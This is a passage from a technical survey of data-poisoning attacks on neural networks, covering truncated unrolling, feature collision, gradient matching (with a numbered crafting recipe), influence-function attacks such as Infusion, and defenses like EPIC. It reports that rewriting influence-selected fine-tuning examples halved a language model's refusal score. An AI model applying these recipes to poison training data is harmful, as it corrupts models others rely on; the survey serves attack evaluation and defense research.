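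Truncation does little harm if the attacker can set a separate poison value for each weight. Both sensitivities are positive, so the truncated gradient has the right sign for each value and is wrong only in size. MetaPoison updates the poisons with Adam, which rescales the step for each pixel and would correct much of the error in size. Shaban and colleagues proved more generally that, under further conditions including a full forward run, even a one-step recursion gives a direction that lowers the outer objective.

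The two-step estimate can have the wrong sign when one pixel affects both weights. Suppose the attacker wants to minimize $0.5\,w_{\text{fast}} - w_{\text{slow}}$. Over the full run, raising the pixel by one unit changes this quantity by $0.5 - 0.99 = -0.49$, so the attacker should raise it. The two-step estimate of the change is $0.095 - 0.002 = +0.093$, so an attacker who relies on it lowers the pixel instead.

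*Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2018) studied a related problem in the tuning of learning rates. The first test used a quadratic loss in 1,000 dimensions, with different curvatures and random noise in every gradient. A schedule optimized for the loss after 250 steps reached a loss of 4.25. A greedy schedule, which chose the best learning rate and momentum for the next step alone, ended at 63.86, worse than the 42.19 reached by keeping the settings fixed.

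The greedy schedule failed because it cut the learning rate too early. A lower learning rate reduces the random fluctuations in steep directions, so the loss drops at once, but the weights then barely move in shallow directions. Wu and colleagues found that this bias toward early cuts requires both noise and curvature that differs across directions. Without noise, the greedy schedule matched the optimized one.

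Real networks behaved similarly. After 20,000 steps of training a small classifier of handwritten digits, the training loss was more than a thousand times higher with the learning-rate schedule chosen using a 100-step horizon than with the one chosen using a 20,000-step horizon. The difference in classification error was less drastic. When the learning rate was instead adjusted during training, a five-step horizon quickly drove it to very small values on both the digits and CIFAR-10.

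A short horizon can still be worth using. Clarke, Oldewage and Hernández-Lobato (2021), in *Scalable One-Pass Optimisation of High-Dimensional Weight-Update Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation*, tuned learning rates and other settings by looking back five steps. They acknowledged the risk of short-horizon bias, but their models improved. The method took two to three times the computing time of ordinary training.

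All of this evidence comes from tuning optimizers, which differs from crafting poisons. A learning rate scales movement in every direction at once, and lowering it reduces the loss right away by suppressing noise. A set of poisons has many thousands of adjustable values and offers no such immediate gain. A similar bias would weaken a poisoning attack only under two conditions. The victim's behavior on the target must depend substantially on directions in which the weights move slowly, and the poisons that work best over two steps must differ from those that work best over the whole run. The second condition could hold because the same pixels affect fast and slow directions, or because the perturbation bound forces a choice between them. Neither condition requires noise, as the two-weight example shows. Both are plausible for deep networks, which Wu and colleagues describe as mostly badly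 conditioned, meaning that their curvature varies greatly between directions, but the learning-rate experiments don't establish either one.

### Tests on poisons

Huang and colleagues varied how many training steps their attack looked ahead. Looking one step ahead produced weak poisons, two to nine steps gave roughly equal results, and twelve did slightly better. They recommended two steps as the best balance between the attack's strength and the computing it required.

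That is a reasonable choice among the horizons tested, but the range was narrow. A 200-epoch run with batches of 125 images has 80,000 steps, and the longest horizon covered 0.015% of them. In the two-weight example, going from two steps to twelve only reduces the imbalance from 95 to 60. We would therefore expect flat results over this range even if slow directions mattered a great deal.

In another of their experiments, the two-step loss tracked the damage to a victim only loosely. They used images of frogs to make networks misclassify an airplane, saved the poisons at intervals during the search, and trained 20 victims on each saved set. The two-step loss fell from about 9 to 4 in the first 25 changes to the poisons and then leveled off. It never went below zero, where a network misclassifies the target. Yet the poisons succeeded against fully trained victims, because their small effects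 accumulate over a long training run. The poisons also kept improving for up to 200 changes. An evaluator who stopped when the two-step loss leveled off, or even after the standard 60 changes, would have underestimated the attack in this case.

A more direct comparison comes from recommender systems, where the poisons are fake users. Tang, Wen and Wang (2020), in *Revisiting Adversarially Learned Injection Attacks Against Recommender Systems*, used a model small enough to unroll completely. Their synthetic dataset had 900 real users, 100 fake ones and 300 items, and training took 100 steps. The attacker wanted one item to appear in as many users' top ten recommendations as possible. It appeared for 56.8% of users when the attacker unrolled all 100 steps, and for 36.8% when the attacker unrolled only the last five. An evaluator who unrolled only those five steps would therefore have missed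 about a third of the attack's effect. Tang and colleagues warn that this fraction can vary with the dataset and the model.

The result was less clear-cut with their second surrogate, a small neural network. Long horizons did much better than ignoring the training steps altogether, as some earlier attacks on recommender systems had done, but unrolling all 100 steps did not work best. Tang and colleagues suggest that a slightly wrong gradient acts like noise and helps the search escape poor local optima. In *An Investigation of the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Meta-Gradients*, Vuorio, Beck and colleagues (2022) make a similar point about reinforcement learning, saying they see no reason to expect the bias to fall steadily as the horizon grows. An evaluator therefore cannot assume that unrolling more steps will always improve the attack, or that a plateau at short horizons will continue at long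 ones.

*Bilevel Optimization with a Lower-level Contraction* (2022) compares methods for poisoning a linear classifier of handwritten digits, a much simpler model than a deep network. A new classifier then trained for 1,000 steps on each method's poisons. Here too, the method that takes several training steps for each change to the poisons did more damage than the single-loop methods, which alternate between one training step and one change to the poisons.

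Two other results show that MetaPoison does not find the strongest poisons available, though neither isolates the horizon as the cause. Huang and colleagues optimized 5,000 poisons together, kept 500 of them, and compared these with 500 poisons optimized directly from the same original images. The subset worked better, so the direct search had not found the best 500. They suggest that a larger set of poisons makes the search easier. Geiping and colleagues later attacked an 18-layer network with a budget of 1%, and measured a success rate of 42.5% for MetaPoison and 90% for their own attack, which unrolls no training steps. Their attack also simulated the random cropping and flipping of images during the victim's training, which may explain part of the gap.

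## Can matching gradients replace the inner training run?

MetaPoison's compute goes to its 24 surrogates and the training steps it simulates on each of them. Two other kinds of attack use less compute because they simulate no training. The attacker freezes the weights of one trained network and optimizes the poisons against a quantity that should predict what training will do. The older kind uses the network's internal features, and the newer kind uses its gradients.

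### Colliding features

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, designed feature collision for victims who fine-tune a network that someone else has already trained. Suppose the attacker wants the victim to label a particular fish as a dog. They start from an image of a dog, $b$, and search for a poison $p$ that still looks like $b$ but has nearly the same features as the fish, $t$:

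$$p = \arg\min_{x} \; \|f(x) - f(t)\|^2 + \mu \, \|x - b\|^2.$$

Here $f$ gives the outputs of the network's second-to-last layer, and $\mu$ sets how closely the poison must resemble the dog. A person checking the data sees a dog and labels it correctly. The final layer then learns to classify the region of feature space around the poison as dog, and the fish lies in that region.

In the main experiment, the victim trained only the last layer of the network, using 1,800 clean images. The search for a poison took at most 1,000 gradient steps on a single image. One poison was enough in all 1,099 attempts, each with a different target. Shafahi and colleagues explain that a perfect success rate is not generally possible. Their last layer had 2,048 trainable weights, more than the number of training images, so it could fit any poison.

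The attack relies on $f$ staying the same. When the victim started from trained weights but retrained all the layers, a single poison failed. The early layers changed until the poison's features were back among those of its own class, while the target's features stayed where they were. With 50 poisons, each overlaid with a faint copy of the target, the success rate rose to about 60%.

A victim who trains from scratch never has the attacker's $f$. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues compared attacks under common conditions in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2021). Feature collision failed in all 100 attempts against ResNet-18 (a standard 18-layer network) trained from scratch.

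### From features to gradients

Training data can change a network's weights only through gradients, whichever layer the weights are in. If the victim takes one small step with learning rate $\eta$, the attack loss becomes approximately

$$L_{\text{adv}}(\theta - \eta \nabla L_{\text{train}}) \approx L_{\text{adv}}(\theta) - \eta \, \big\langle \nabla L_{\text{adv}}(\theta), \, \nabla L_{\text{train}}(\theta) \big\rangle.$$

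A poison therefore helps the attacker if its training gradient points in the same direction as the gradient of the attack loss. An attacker with no restrictions could add the target to the training data with the wrong label, and the two gradients would be identical at every stage of training. Geiping and colleagues look for slightly altered, correctly labeled images whose training gradient approximates this one.

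Matching its size as well as its direction is not realistic, because gradient sizes vary enormously during training. They match only the direction. With $\theta_c$ for the weights of a network trained on clean data, and $g_p(\delta)$ for the sum of the poisons' training gradients at those weights, they minimize

$$\mathcal{B}(\delta) = 1 - \frac{\big\langle \nabla L_{\text{adv}}(\theta_c), \, g_p(\delta) \big\rangle}{\|\nabla L_{\text{adv}}(\theta_c)\| \; \|g_p(\delta)\|}.$$

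The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. $\mathcal{B}$ is 0 if they point the same way, 1 if they are perpendicular and 2 if they are opposed. The attack runs as follows:

1. Train one network on clean data, or download one.
2. Choose images from the class that the attacker wants the victim to see in the target, and add random changes within the perturbation bound.
3. Randomly shift, crop or flip each poison, as the victim's data augmentation will do, and compute $\mathcal{B}$.
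4. Differentiate $\mathcal{B}$ with respect to the original pixels, adjust the poisons, and clip them to the bound.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the poisons have changed 250 times.
6. Start again from new random changes, eight times in all, and keep the set with the lowest $\mathcal{B}$.

Step 4 requires differentiating through a gradient, as in an exact attack, but only at one set of weights and only for the poisoned images. On CIFAR-10 with 500 poisons, the 2,000 updates process one million images, the same number as 20 epochs of ordinary training. Each image takes two to three times the usual computing because of the second differentiation. The victim networks in these experiments trained for 40 epochs, so the search uses roughly 1 to 1.5 training-run equivalents, and training the clean network adds one more. An exact attack of 100 steps would use 600 to 700 equivalents.

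Gradient matching saves less computation as the number of poisons grows. Goldblum and colleagues describe using the same objective to poison every image in a dataset, making it useless to anyone who trains on it without permission. With the same number of updates, that would take 2,000 passes over the whole dataset.

### Why it beats a one-step lookahead

Truncated unrolling with a horizon of one step reduces to the first-order formula above. Huang and colleagues tried that horizon in MetaPoison, and the poisons were weak. Geiping and colleagues' experiments suggest why gradient matching, a very similar method, did better.

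The standard test used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with a 1% budget and a bound of 16 (out of 255 brightness levels). The full attack, with 250 updates, succeeded 91% of the time. With 50 updates, close to the 60 in MetaPoison's standard search, it succeeded 40% of the time. Matching the size of the gradients as well as their direction reduced the success rate from 91% to 61%, but it made the attack stronger on versions of ResNet-18 with less than a quarter of the usual width.

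Data augmentation had an even larger effect. The attack always succeeded when neither the attacker nor the victim used it. When only the victim did, the success rate fell to 32.5%, because a shifted or flipped poison no longer produces the gradient the attacker designed. Having the attacker differentiate through the same random transformations raised the rate to 91%.

An ensemble of eight networks, without the differentiated augmentation, reached 79%. The published table lists its victims as trained without augmentation, but this is probably a misprint, since a single network already scored 100% against such victims. The ensemble requires training eight networks, whereas the differentiated augmentation adds almost no computing.

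### Does the alignment last?

Geiping and colleagues offer a theoretical reason why the attack can work, which they call Proposition 1. Suppose the victim uses plain gradient descent with step sizes $\alpha_k$, the attack loss is $\beta$-smooth and bounded below, and $\gamma_k$ is the angle between $\nabla L_{\text{adv}}$ and $\nabla L_{\text{train}}$ at step $k$. Smoothness then gives

$$L_{\text{adv}}(\theta_{k+1}) \le L_{\text{adv}}(\theta_k) - \alpha_k \|\nabla L_{\text{adv}}\| \, \|\nabla L_{\text{train}}\| \cos\gamma_k + \alpha_k^2 \beta \, \|\nabla L_{\text{train}}\|^2.$$

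The second term on the right is the attacker's gain from a step that goes partly in the right direction. The third is the most that curvature can take back. The attack loss falls if the gain is larger, which is true when, for some fixed $c < 1$,

$$\alpha_k \beta < c \, \cos\gamma_k \, \frac{\|\nabla L_{\text{adv}}(\theta_k)\|}{\|\nabla L_{\text{train}}(\theta_k)\|}.$$

(The printed proposition inverts the ratio of the two norms, but the proof in the appendix uses the form given here.) If, in addition, $\cos\gamma_k$ stays above some positive number from a certain step onward, then by the proposition the gradient of the attack loss goes to zero. As the victim lowers the training loss, the attack loss also falls until it levels off.

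The conclusion also requires that the steps not shrink too quickly, a condition the statement omits. Otherwise, training can stop anywhere. Nor does the conclusion guarantee a successful attack, because a loss can level off while still high.

The main assumption is that the gradients stay aligned. The attacker aligns them only at $\theta_c$, but the victim starts from random weights and may never come near $\theta_c$. The attacker also aligns the gradient of the poisons, while the proposition concerns the gradient of all the training data, 99% of which is clean.

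An invented example shows how much the clean data could matter. Suppose the clean data's average gradient has a cosine of $-0.01$ with the attack gradient, and the poisons' average gradient has a cosine of 0.5. At a 1% budget, the combined gradient has a positive cosine with the attack gradient only if the poisons' average gradient is at least about twice as large as the clean one. This condition is easier to meet late in training, when the network fits the clean data well and the clean gradient is small.

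Geiping and colleagues measured the alignment while training one ResNet-18 on poisoned data and another on clean data. For each epoch, they averaged the cosine between the attack gradient and the gradient of each batch. The average was positive for both networks early in training, but it stayed positive only for the poisoned one. On clean data, training raised the attack loss. The poisons therefore kept their effect even at weights far from those at which the attacker optimized them.

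This measurement is good evidence for the mechanism, but it shows less than the proposition assumes. It covers a single pair of networks, and an average over an epoch can be positive even if many steps go the wrong way. With batches of 128 images and a 1% budget, over a quarter of the batches contain no poison. The measurement also doesn't explain what happens on targets where the attack fails.

### Results on small and large datasets

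Geiping and colleagues compared objectives by changing only the objective in their own attack and keeping its search procedure and augmentation. They drew ten random combinations of target and poison class, and trained eight new victim models on each set of poisons. One alternative was Bullseye Polytope, a refinement of feature collision that surrounds the target with poisons in feature space. They ran MetaPoison with its original code.

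| Attack | Success on a six-layer network | Success on ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | 86.3% | 90.0% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 78.8% | 3.8% |
| Feature collision | 52.5% | 1.3% |
| MetaPoison | 35.0% | 42.5% |

The perturbation bound was 32 for the six-layer network and 16 for ResNet-18, except for MetaPoison, which did better with 16 on both. Features from one network were still fairly informative about another when both were shallow, but almost useless for the deeper one. The comparison with MetaPoison is less fair because Huang and colleagues had tuned it for a bound of 8 combined with small color changes.

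Schwarzschild and colleagues used a bound of 8 for every attack. In 100 random trials against ResNet-18, gradient matching succeeded in 45% and feature collision in 0%. Gradient matching was less successful against architectures other than the one the attacker had used. On TinyImageNet, a larger dataset with 200 classes, Bullseye Polytope scored 44% and gradient matching 32%. That difference could easily be chance, since it is 11 successes against 8 in only 25 trials each.

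Needing less computation made a new attack possible on ImageNet. Geiping and colleagues poisoned it in under four GPU-hours, using a pretrained network that anyone can download. They estimate that MetaPoison would need over 500 GPU-days, about 3,000 times as long, though the real ratio may be smaller because they probably overcounted MetaPoison's epochs.

By the same figures, one epoch on ImageNet takes around 1.35 GPU-hours, and training a victim model for 40 epochs takes about 54. Crafting the poisons therefore took less than a tenth of the computing needed to train one victim to test them. With a budget of 0.05% and a bound of 8, the attack succeeded 80% of the time, but each set of poisons was tested on only one victim.

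The attacker also doesn't need to know much about the rest of the data. In one ImageNet test, the attacker's network and the victim's network each trained on a different random half of the images, and the attack still succeeded in four of five runs.

### Targets that resist

These success rates, from 2020 and 2021, are averages over random targets. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* that success varied widely around the average. They applied gradient matching to 100 airplane images from CIFAR-10, aiming for each of the nine other classes, with eight victims per attack. The mean success rate was 79%. In 59% of the 900 cases, all eight victims misclassified the target as planned, but in 17%, at most three did.

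Xu and colleagues could partly predict which targets would resist the attack by training 100 clean networks and recording how often each network, at each epoch, classified the image correctly. The attack succeeded 47% of the time on airplanes that clean networks almost always classified correctly, and 94% of the time on those they often got wrong. Part of this gap may come from targets that need no poison. Across all ten classes, a clean network already gave the attacker's label in 1,135 of 9,000 combinations of target and label. The prediction failed on TinyImageNet, where they suspect that the networks had too few images per class to train well.

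Raising the budget from 1% to 5% increased the success rate on ten resistant targets only from 64% to 73%. On ten easy targets, the attack succeeded 70% of the time with a budget of just 0.1%.

Xu and colleagues conclude that the difficulty depends largely on the target itself. Their experiments can't fully establish this, because the budget test used only gradient matching. A resistant target might be hard for any attacker, or a single clean network might approximate training poorly for that target, and a search using more compute would succeed. They advise reporting success on the hardest targets, which tests the attack more strictly, but for the same reason a low score doesn't show that those targets are safe.

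Attacking several targets at once is also difficult. When Geiping and colleagues divided the 1% budget among four targets, their success rate per target fell from 90% to 36%, because the same poisons had to match four different gradients.

### What a frozen network cannot show

Comparing gradient matching with the metagradient makes the approximation precise. If the victim uses plain gradient descent and $z$ again stands for the poisoned pixels, the metagradient is

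$$-\eta \sum_{t=1}^{T} A_t \, \frac{\partial}{\partial z} \nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}(s_{t-1}, z).$$

Now put the clean weights $\theta_c$ in place of every state $s_{t-1}$, and the attack gradient at $\theta_c$ in place of every $A_t$. The sum becomes

$$-\eta \, T \, \frac{\partial}{\partial z} \big\langle \nabla L_{\text{adv}}(\theta_c), \, \nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}(\theta_c, z) \big\rangle,$$

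which is gradient matching before the division by the norms. The first substitution ignores the path that training takes, including the way the poisons themselves bend it. The second ignores what later training does to an early change in the weights, which it may amplify or erase.

In the earlier example with a fast and a slow weight, this approximation gives a ratio of 100 to 1 for the poison's effects on the two weights, although the final effects are almost equal. A two-step lookahead is slightly more accurate. Gradient matching still beat MetaPoison, so on these datasets a thorough search probably mattered more than a slightly longer horizon. Neither attack comes close to covering a full training run, so the comparison doesn't show how much a long horizon would add.

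One inexpensive remedy is to prepare for victims that end up at somewhat different weights. He, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Sharpness-Aware Data Poisoning Attack*, move the network's weights a short distance $\rho$ in the direction that hurts the attack most, and match the attack gradient at that point:

$$\theta_c + \rho \, \frac{\nabla L_{\text{adv}}(\theta_c)}{\|\nabla L_{\text{adv}}(\theta_c)\|}.$$

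This requires only one extra gradient on the target, and He and colleagues report that it strengthens several kinds of attack. It accounts for a victim whose weights are close to the original network's, but it still doesn't model how training on the poisons changes those weights.

Some defenses exploit that movement. In *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022) tried different combinations of 500 gradient-matching poisons and found that about 8% of them, some 40 images, were responsible for the attack's success. They argue that when training starts from scratch, small pixel changes can make only a few images closely match the target's gradient. If most of the poisoned images do nothing, the attack is probably much weaker than the strongest one the same budget allows.

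During training, the gradients of these effective poisons move away from those of their own class and toward the target's. They follow different paths, so within a few epochs, before the attack takes effect, the poisons are isolated from clean images and one another. Yang and colleagues' defense, EPIC, repeatedly groups the examples in each class by their gradients and drops any example left alone in its group. It greatly reduced the success of gradient matching with little loss of accuracy.

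An attacker who looks only at a frozen clean network cannot see this isolation develop, and no term in $\mathcal{B}$ penalizes it. Yang and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the defense, but the main attacks they name for their tests, including gradient matching, are older than EPIC. Filters based on unusual features perform much worse. Geiping and colleagues discarded the most unusual 10% of a class containing 2,000 poisons and caught 248, compared with the 200 that random removal would have caught.

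In a similar case, the 2025 paper *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* tests RandEigen, a method of combining gradients that limits the influence of a malicious minority. On handwritten digits, RandEigen cut the success rate of gradient matching from 87.0% to 4.2%, while accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. The attack used its default parameters and had no term to keep the poisons' gradients from standing out, so the result doesn't show how well RandEigen would work against an attack with such a term.

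Gradient matching still works against some defenses that act during training. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026) applies the attack to models that predict how an environment will respond to a robot's actions. In a simulated walking task, the attack remained effective against TRIM, which repeatedly refits the model to the examples it predicts best. This agrees with Yang and colleagues' finding on images that the effective poisons are not the examples with the highest loss.

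Gradient matching remains a standard test for new defenses. *SAGE* (2026) proposes a defense that cleans training data by comparing it with verified examples, and tests it against gradient matching on victim models trained from scratch. It runs 20 trials per setting, using the hyperparameters from Schwarzschild and colleagues' benchmark. The benchmark predates the defense by five years, so an attack that uses those hyperparameters unchanged is not adaptive.

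## How well do influence functions predict the effect of an edit?

An influence function gives a first-order estimate of how a trained model would change if someone reweighted or edited one of its training examples, without a new training run. Unlike gradient matching, which treats every direction in weight space as equally important, it accounts for the curvature of the loss. A poison gradient of a given size moves the weights much further in directions where the loss is flat than in directions where it curves steeply, because the rest of the data limits movement in the steep directions.

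### The influence of one edit

Statisticians have used influence functions since the 1970s. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted them to modern machine learning models. Suppose the weights $\hat\theta$ minimize $R(\theta)$, the average loss over $n$ training examples. To replace an example $z$ with an edited version $z_\delta$, shift a weight of $\epsilon$ from one to the other:

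$$\theta_\epsilon = \arg\min_\theta \; R(\theta) + \epsilon\,\big[L(z_\delta, \theta) - L(z, \theta)\big].$$

At $\epsilon = 1/n$ the replacement is complete. Each minimum has a zero gradient, so to first order the weights move by $-\epsilon H^{-1}$ times the difference between the gradients of the edited and the original example, where $H$ is the Hessian of $R$. If the edit $\delta$ is small, that difference is roughly the mixed derivative times the edit, which gives

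$$\Delta\theta \approx -\frac{1}{n}\, H^{-1} \big[\nabla_x \nabla_\theta L(z, \hat\theta)\big]\, \delta.$$

The mixed derivative converts the edit into a change in the example's gradient, and the inverse Hessian converts that change into a shift of the minimum. Koh and Liang point out that this calculation is mathematically equivalent to the earlier gradient attacks on convex models.

The predicted change in the attacker's objective is

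$$\Delta L_{\text{adv}} \approx -\frac{1}{n}\, \delta \cdot \nabla_x \big\langle \nabla_\theta L(z, \hat\theta),\, v \big\rangle, \qquad v = H^{-1} \nabla L_{\text{adv}}(\hat\theta).$$

The attacker computes $v$ once and reuses it for every training example. If $v$ were $\nabla L_{\text{adv}}$, the method would be gradient matching without dividing by the norms.

The derivation needs a model that has converged to a minimum, a Hessian that has an inverse, and a small edit.

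### A slope to check by hand

The line through the origin that best fits the points (1, 1) and (2, 2), with half the squared error as the loss, has slope 1. We then move the second point from $x = 2$ to $x = 2 + \delta$ and leave its height at 2. The Hessian is $(1^2 + 2^2)/2 = 5/2$, and the mixed derivative is $2\theta x - y = 2$. The predicted change in the slope is therefore $-\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac25 \cdot 2\delta = -0.4\delta$.

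| Move $\delta$ | Influence estimate | Slope after refitting |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1.8 | 1.00 |
| −1 | 1.4 | 1.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.70 |
| 3 | −0.2 | 0.42 |

Every condition except the small edit holds exactly here, so the errors come only from the size of the move. At $\delta = 3$ the estimated slope has the wrong sign. An attacker who wants a steeper line would move the point left, and the formula predicts a slope of 1.8 at $\delta = -2$. But that move puts the point at $x = 0$, where it doesn't affect a line through the origin, so the actual slope is back at 1. Small steps with a refit after each would have stopped near $x = 0.62$, where the slope peaks at 1.62.

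The error arises mainly because the formula uses the Hessian from before the edit. Moving the point to $x = 5$ raises the Hessian from 2.5 to 13, which makes the line much harder to shift. Replacing the mixed derivative with the exact difference between the two gradients doesn't help if the formula still uses the old Hessian. At $\delta = 1$ this gives 0.4, which is further from the true 0.7 than the original estimate.

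Edits also interact, so their separate effects don't add up to their combined effect. Moving only the first point by 1 and refitting lowers the slope by 0.25, and moving only the second lowers it by 0.30. Moving both lowers it by 0.38, which is less than the sum of the separate effects, 0.55. An attacker who edits a hundred examples and adds up their separate influences ignores many more of these interactions. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) corrects for them with a term for each pair of examples. Without such a correction, picking the examples with the highest individual scores tends to produce a redundant set, because the most influential examples resemble one another.

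Koh and Liang's own attack avoided most of these problems. They used a network that classifies images as dogs or fish, and retrained only its last layer, which is a convex problem. At each of 100 steps, they moved the pixels slightly along the influence gradient and then retrained the layer. Editing one of the 1,800 training images flipped the prediction on 57% of 591 test images, attacked one at a time. Editing two flipped 77%, and editing ten flipped all but one.

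An attacker could not deliver the edits in an ordinary 8-bit image file, because they were so small that rounding would erase them. But in the network's feature space, the edits moved the images about as far as a typical image lies from the center of its class, which a defender might notice. Ambiguous or mislabeled images made effective poisons, because the model's high loss on them gives them more influence.

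### What the large-network versions estimate

A deep network rarely meets the formula's conditions when all its layers are retrained. Training stops before the loss reaches a minimum, and the Hessian has many eigenvalues near zero and some that are negative. Researchers usually make three changes to the formula.

The simplest is damping, which adds a constant $\mu$ to every eigenvalue of the Hessian before inverting it. In the discussion of truncated unrolling, the learning rate times the curvature was 0.1 for the fast weight and 0.001 for the slow one. Without damping, the influence formula gives a sensitivity of 1 for both, which is right for a long run. With $\eta\mu = 0.01$, it gives 0.91 and 0.09, close to the 1.00 and 0.095 that 100 training steps produce. Damping therefore acts much like a shorter horizon. With very heavy damping, the inverse becomes a constant multiple of the identity,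 and the method becomes unnormalized gradient matching.

Damping alone may not make the matrix safe to invert. In *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023) found an eigenvalue of about −5 in an image classifier, and their damping of around 0.0001 was too small to make it positive. A common remedy is to use the Gauss-Newton matrix, which has no negative eigenvalues for the usual losses. It keeps the curvature of the loss with respect to the network's outputs but treats the outputs as linear in the weights.

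The matrix is still far too large to store. EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) treats each layer separately and approximates that layer's block of the matrix using the Kronecker product of two small matrices. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the block has $10^{12}$ entries and each small matrix has $10^6$. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) used this approximation, with damping, on language models.

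These changes alter the question as well as the arithmetic. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, showed that, for removing an example $z$, the modified formula approximates the solution of a different problem:

$$\arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} D_i(\theta, \theta^s) \;-\; \frac{1}{n} L(z, \theta) \;+\; \frac{\mu}{2}\,\|\theta - \theta^s\|^2.$$

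Here $\theta^s$ are the weights at which training stopped, and $D_i$ is a penalty for changing the network's prediction on example $i$. The solution is called the proximal Bregman response function. It describes a trained network that unlearns one example while keeping its other predictions, and its weights, close to where they were. A poisoning victim instead trains a new network on the changed data.

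Bae and colleagues removed 20 random examples, one at a time, from the training data of networks that classify handwritten digits. For a 20-layer ResNet, the influence estimates had a correlation of 0.81 with the results of this modified problem, 0.02 with those of retraining from the finished weights, and 0.09 with those of retraining from the original starting weights. Correlations based on only 20 removals are imprecise. Removing one ordinary example barely changes a network, so small differences between runs can hide the effect.

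Koh and Liang had earlier found a correlation of 0.86 on a network that had not converged. But their network had only 2,616 parameters, they tested only the 100 most influential examples, and they continued training from the existing weights.

Schioppa and colleagues studied why these predictions fail. They proved that the formula can work even when the loss is non-convex. If the Hessian is invertible at a point where the original loss has zero gradient, the slightly changed loss also has a zero-gradient point nearby, and the formula approximates its position. However, retraining is not guaranteed to reach that point. Even with the same data order and random choices, a small change in the loss can make two training runs diverge exponentially.

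They then tested how long the predictions stay accurate. Starting from a saved network, they lowered the weight of one training example, continued training, and compared the actual and predicted changes in test loss at every step. For BERT, a language model they fine-tuned to classify sentiment, the correlation was high after a few steps but soon fell to around zero. For an image classifier, it was lower from the start and declined steadily. They concluded that influence functions can predict the effect of an edit for only a limited number of training steps.

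### Infusion and the last epoch

Rosser, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *Infusion*, built a poisoning attack from these approximations. On CIFAR-10 it works as follows:

1. Train a small ResNet on 45,000 images for ten epochs. Choose a test image and a target class.
2. Use EK-FAC to score the influence of every training image on the target, and select the 100 with the most negative scores.
3. Change the pixels of these images over 50 gradient steps, to raise the predicted probability of the target class.
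4. Return to the network as it was after epoch 9, put the edited images in place of the originals, and train for one more epoch.

The attack by Rosser and colleagues changes 0.2% of the data. Unlike Koh and Liang, they did not retrain the model between gradient steps, so the whole edit relies on predictions made at one set of weights.

The 2,000 trials paired each of 200 test images with all ten classes. The probability of the target class rose in every trial, by 23 percentage points on average. The share of trials in which the target was the network's top choice rose from 10% to 37%. It started at 10% because one of the ten targets for each image was the class the network already predicted. In the other 1,800 trials, the attack changed the prediction to the target in 547, or 30%.

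Random noise of the same size had almost no effect. Choosing images at random or by the most positive scores worked less well than the attack's own selection. Replacing all 100 images with copies of the test image under the target label usually worked better than Infusion, but a person checking the labels could spot those copies.

Retraining only the last epoch is a much easier test than training from scratch. The victim shares the attacker's first nine epochs, including the optimizer state, so it starts close to the weights at which the attacker computed the influence and has only about 2,800 steps to drift from them. This largely removes the gap that Bae and colleagues describe between continuing from trained weights and training from scratch. A real victim who trains from scratch would start from weights the attacker has never seen.

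Rosser and colleagues also restarted training from earlier points, including a full ten-epoch run from scratch. The effect generally shrank as the retraining grew longer. Longer retraining shows the victim the poisons more often, which should help the attacker. The decline therefore suggests that the predicted direction was no longer right for the weights the victim passed through. They write that there is no good evidence that the current attacks would survive full pretraining, and the effects on language models were even weaker. If Infusion fails against a defended victim trained from scratch, the defense may not be the main reason.

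### Finding good examples to change

An inaccurate estimate of an edit's effect may still be useful for choosing which examples to edit. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, tested influence functions separately for predicting effects and for choosing examples, using four open-weight language models with one to seven billion parameters. They ranked the examples in a fine-tuning dataset by their influence on a behavior, mainly declining to answer unanswerable questions. They called the top 2.5% "helpful" and the bottom 2.5% "harmful", then retrained the model after deleting these examples, doubling their weight, or rewriting their responses.

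Influence functions are supposed to predict the effects of deleting and doubling examples. Neither change reliably did better than leaving the data alone, and some changes had the opposite of the predicted effect. Rewriting the responses to encourage or discourage the behavior moved it in the intended direction, and by much more than rewriting random examples did.

They repeated the experiment on one model's refusals of harmful requests. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model scored 0.841 on HarmBench, a safety test where higher scores mean a safer model.

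| Change to the selected examples | "Helpful" examples | "Harmful" examples | Random examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Weight doubled | 0.816 | 0.863 | 0.853 |
| Rewritten to encourage refusal | 0.859 | 0.838 | 0.844 |
| Rewritten to discourage refusal | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.631 |

Doubling the weight of the "helpful" examples lowered the score, when it should have raised it. Rewriting the same examples to discourage refusal halved the score, while rewriting random ones cut it by a quarter. But on another safety test, DAN, rewriting random examples led to a lower score (0.520) than rewriting the "helpful" ones (0.567).

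Luo and colleagues stress that rewriting an example replaces its gradient with a different one, rather than making a larger version of the change the formula describes. Rewriting also teaches the unwanted behavior openly, so it is closer to a heuristic poison in a well-chosen place than to Infusion's subtle edits. This is evidence that influence can help an attacker decide where to put a poison, but much weaker evidence that an attacker can use it to design one.

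Other evidence from 2026 is also mixed. Luo and colleagues cite an analysis by Rosser and Lee as another case in which selecting data by influence worked little better than selecting it at random. A reader who tried to replicate the part on models' use of bold text found that removing the bold from the right data did help. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) retrained small language models on controlled splits of the data. High-influence examples were relevant on average but did not always contain the property under study.

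### Influence through the whole run

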